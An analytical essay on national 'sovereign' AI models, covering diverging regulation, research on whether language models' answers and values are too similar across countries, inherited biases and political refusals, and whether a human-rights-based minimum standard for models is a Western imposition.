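Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a workshop in June 2026, suggests that differences in values are not the main obstacle to common safety rules. It finds that debates about sovereign AI mostly concern dependence on foreign suppliers. Many governments see rogue AI agents or AI-assisted biological attacks as more remote concerns than jobs and access to technology. When the American government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the reaction abroad was mainly alarm that Washington had a "kill switch", although the case also showed that a model might be dangerous.

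Rules on AI have already diverged. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites the European Union's AI Act, China's registration system and the separate laws of American states as examples. None of these differences depends on how a model answers questions about marriage or religion.

Countries can also agree on safety without sharing values. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons while each hoped the other's political system would fail. Facing the same danger may matter more than sharing a culture. Stanford FSI expects that serious cross-border harm, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, could bring governments closer together.

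National models could still make an agreement harder to enforce. The agreement would have to cover dozens of developers instead of a few, and Chae and colleagues found that national models often had weaker safeguards than the leading global ones. A government that built its own model to escape foreign control may also be reluctant to let foreign inspectors test it.

### The opposite worry: too much alike

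*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that different language models give very similar answers even to open-ended requests, and that this threatens human creativity in the long term. In its best-known example, it reports that many models' responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into two clusters. If models from different developers write such similar metaphors, national models might offer much less variety than their number suggests.

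Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined this evidence and found it weaker than it looked. They grouped the metaphors in several ways, including by what each one compares time to, and none of the groupings supported the description of two clusters. The original paper had also compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated ones. Two metaphors about time will nearly always resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe, so this comparison makes models look alike almost automatically. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real.

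The evidence on values is more direct. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, gave five agents the identities of people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, and asked them 223 questions from the World Values Survey. They measured how far apart two agents were with the formula:

difference = √[ Σ (xₖ − yₖ)² ] / √[ Σ Δₖ² ]

Here xₖ and yₖ are the two agents' answers to question k, and Δₖ is the largest possible gap on that question. The result is 0 if the agents agree on everything and 1 if they are as far apart as possible on every question. The table shows the average over all pairs of agents, multiplied by 100.

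| Who answered | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People (the most common answer in each country) | 44.1 |
| Best mixture of models | about 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20.4 |

None of the 18 models reproduced the differences between the five countries, and some of the variation they did show was random. Running each agent on a different model increased the variation, but even the best of 1.89 million combinations fell short of the human level. When the agents could see one another's answers, their answers became more similar. In a simulated public budgeting exercise, the less varied groups of agents covered a narrower range of priorities.

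Agreement between such agents may also favour one side. In an example from *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025), two agents from different cultures debated a conflict of values, and the agent with the minority view gradually adopted the WEIRD view. When the agents used a structured negotiation instead, both gave the highest priority to respecting sovereignty. This is only one example, but it suggests agents from different cultures might reach agreement too easily.

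These agents were general-purpose models playing a role, and properly trained national models might differ more. But many national models come from the same few sources. CSET reports that Chinese developers hold nine of the top ten places for quality among open models. The Chinese company Zhipu AI markets "sovereign LLM infrastructure" to foreign governments, which combines its models with hardware kept in the customer's country. CSET's list of these countries includes Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Kenya. A government that uses this infrastructure can keep its data inside its borders, but it still depends on a foreign model.

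Some traits of the original model survive adaptation more than others. Christian and colleagues found that differences between Llama and Gemma persisted through tens of thousands of comparisons, and Sarvam-M stayed close to Mistral's values after its Indian training. A model can also acquire another model's preferences by training on its answers. Favoring some countries over others may be easier to avoid. Bladon and Bent measured this bias as the standard deviation of a model's preferences across countries. In six of seven model families, it was 2.4 to 8.9 percentage points in the base model and 7.7 to 33.6 in the chat model. Developers may therefore inherit less of this bias if they start from a base model instead of a chat model, although the base model may have preferences that the test didn't detect.

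Political restrictions could also spread with a model. A filter on a company's own service doesn't affect developers who download the model, but a restriction trained into the model is present in every copy. Liu and colleagues could not separate the effects of filters from those of training, but they found that two small downloadable models, one of them Chinese, refused requests about China more often (37%) than the same requests about a foreign country (22%).

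Fears of division and sameness could both be justified, because they concern different subjects. Models from rival countries may give much the same advice about careers and marriage, even though their users' values differ there. The same models may give conflicting accounts of a protest or a border dispute, where users most need shared facts.

### Conditions for variety without division

Buyl and colleagues doubt that a regulator could make models neutral, because people disagree about what neutrality is. They think a variety of viewpoints is healthy as long as developers are open about their choices and no small group of companies controls the market. De Bie compares this with press freedom and, as Dolan reports, proposes a "freedom of AI" that would protect variety and prevent monopolies without imposing particular views.

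Under this approach, people need to be free to use foreign models, but some governments restrict them. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. Democracies restrict foreign models too, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the opinions the models express. Chatham House notes that DeepSeek faces bans from German app stores over data protection. Access alone won't help people who never compare models' answers, but it lets journalists, teachers and opposition parties compare them.

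Developers could also publish the values they train a model to follow, as the Apertus team did with its charter. To be useful, such a document should list the subjects the model avoids and identify who made that decision, because users cannot tell from phrases like "core socialist values" or "democratic values" which questions a model will refuse.

A published document does not establish how a model behaves, so countries would also need shared tests. The method of Liu and colleagues would be a good start, because any country can use it on any model. Testers write a request, change only the country's name and compare the answers. They could ask a Turkish model the same question about Turkey, Greece and an invented country. Native speakers should run the tests in each model's main language and count evasions and omissions as well as refusals. If each country tested only its rivals' models,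 the results would probably cause further disputes, so researchers from several countries would have to agree on the questions.

The last condition is a common floor, a short list of things that no model should do, whatever the local majority thinks. Most proposals base this list on human rights. It might forbid helping a government identify members of a minority for persecution. Without it, a government could use "respect for local values" to justify almost anything it wanted.

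### Is the common floor Western?

One objection is that human rights are themselves a Western idea, so a minimum standard based on them would bring back the bias that national models are meant to correct. When the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, most of Africa and much of Asia were still under colonial rule. The American Anthropological Association had warned a year earlier that such a declaration might merely express the values of Western Europe and America. Some of the models' most Western answers, such as those that emphasize personal autonomy, resemble the language of rights.

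One reply uses the American philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies can support the same political principles for different reasons. A Muslim may oppose torture because God gave human beings dignity, a Buddhist because of compassion and a secular liberal because of individual rights. All three can agree that a model shouldn't help a torturer. Fischer and Schwartz found that people in most countries largely agree on which values matter most, which gives this reply some support.

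Agreement weakens as more rights are added to the list. When Rawls applied his theory to relations between peoples, he kept only a few urgent rights, such as freedom from slavery and mass killing, and left out full democratic rights. A minimum set of rights that everyone could accept for their own reasons might therefore not include a right to criticise the government.

Another reply is that non-Western states have already accepted many of the minimum standards. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights passed with 48 votes in favour and none against, while eight states abstained, including Saudi Arabia and the Soviet Union. Its drafters included Peng Chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon, and Hansa Mehta of India had the words "all men" changed to "all human beings". In 2021, the member states of UNESCO, including China, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics that rejects the use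 of AI for mass surveillance. Every member of the United Nations except the United States has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which requires governments to protect children from violence.

Models condemn beating children more than people in Egypt, Brazil or India do. A developer who leaves the gap in place can defend the choice by citing that convention, which all three countries have joined, instead of appealing to American opinion.

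However, treaty signatures are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because governments can sign without asking their citizens or intending to comply. Some joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child with reservations that put Islamic law first, and China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. Still, a government that has signed a treaty has a weak case for calling it foreign when its citizens cite it.

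I think the objection succeeds against a long list of rights but mostly fails against a short one, which would leave national models plenty of room to differ. The Universal Declaration requires the free consent of both people to a marriage, so no model should help a family force a daughter to marry. But an Indian model and a Swedish one could reasonably disagree about whether she should take her parents' advice about a suitable husband.
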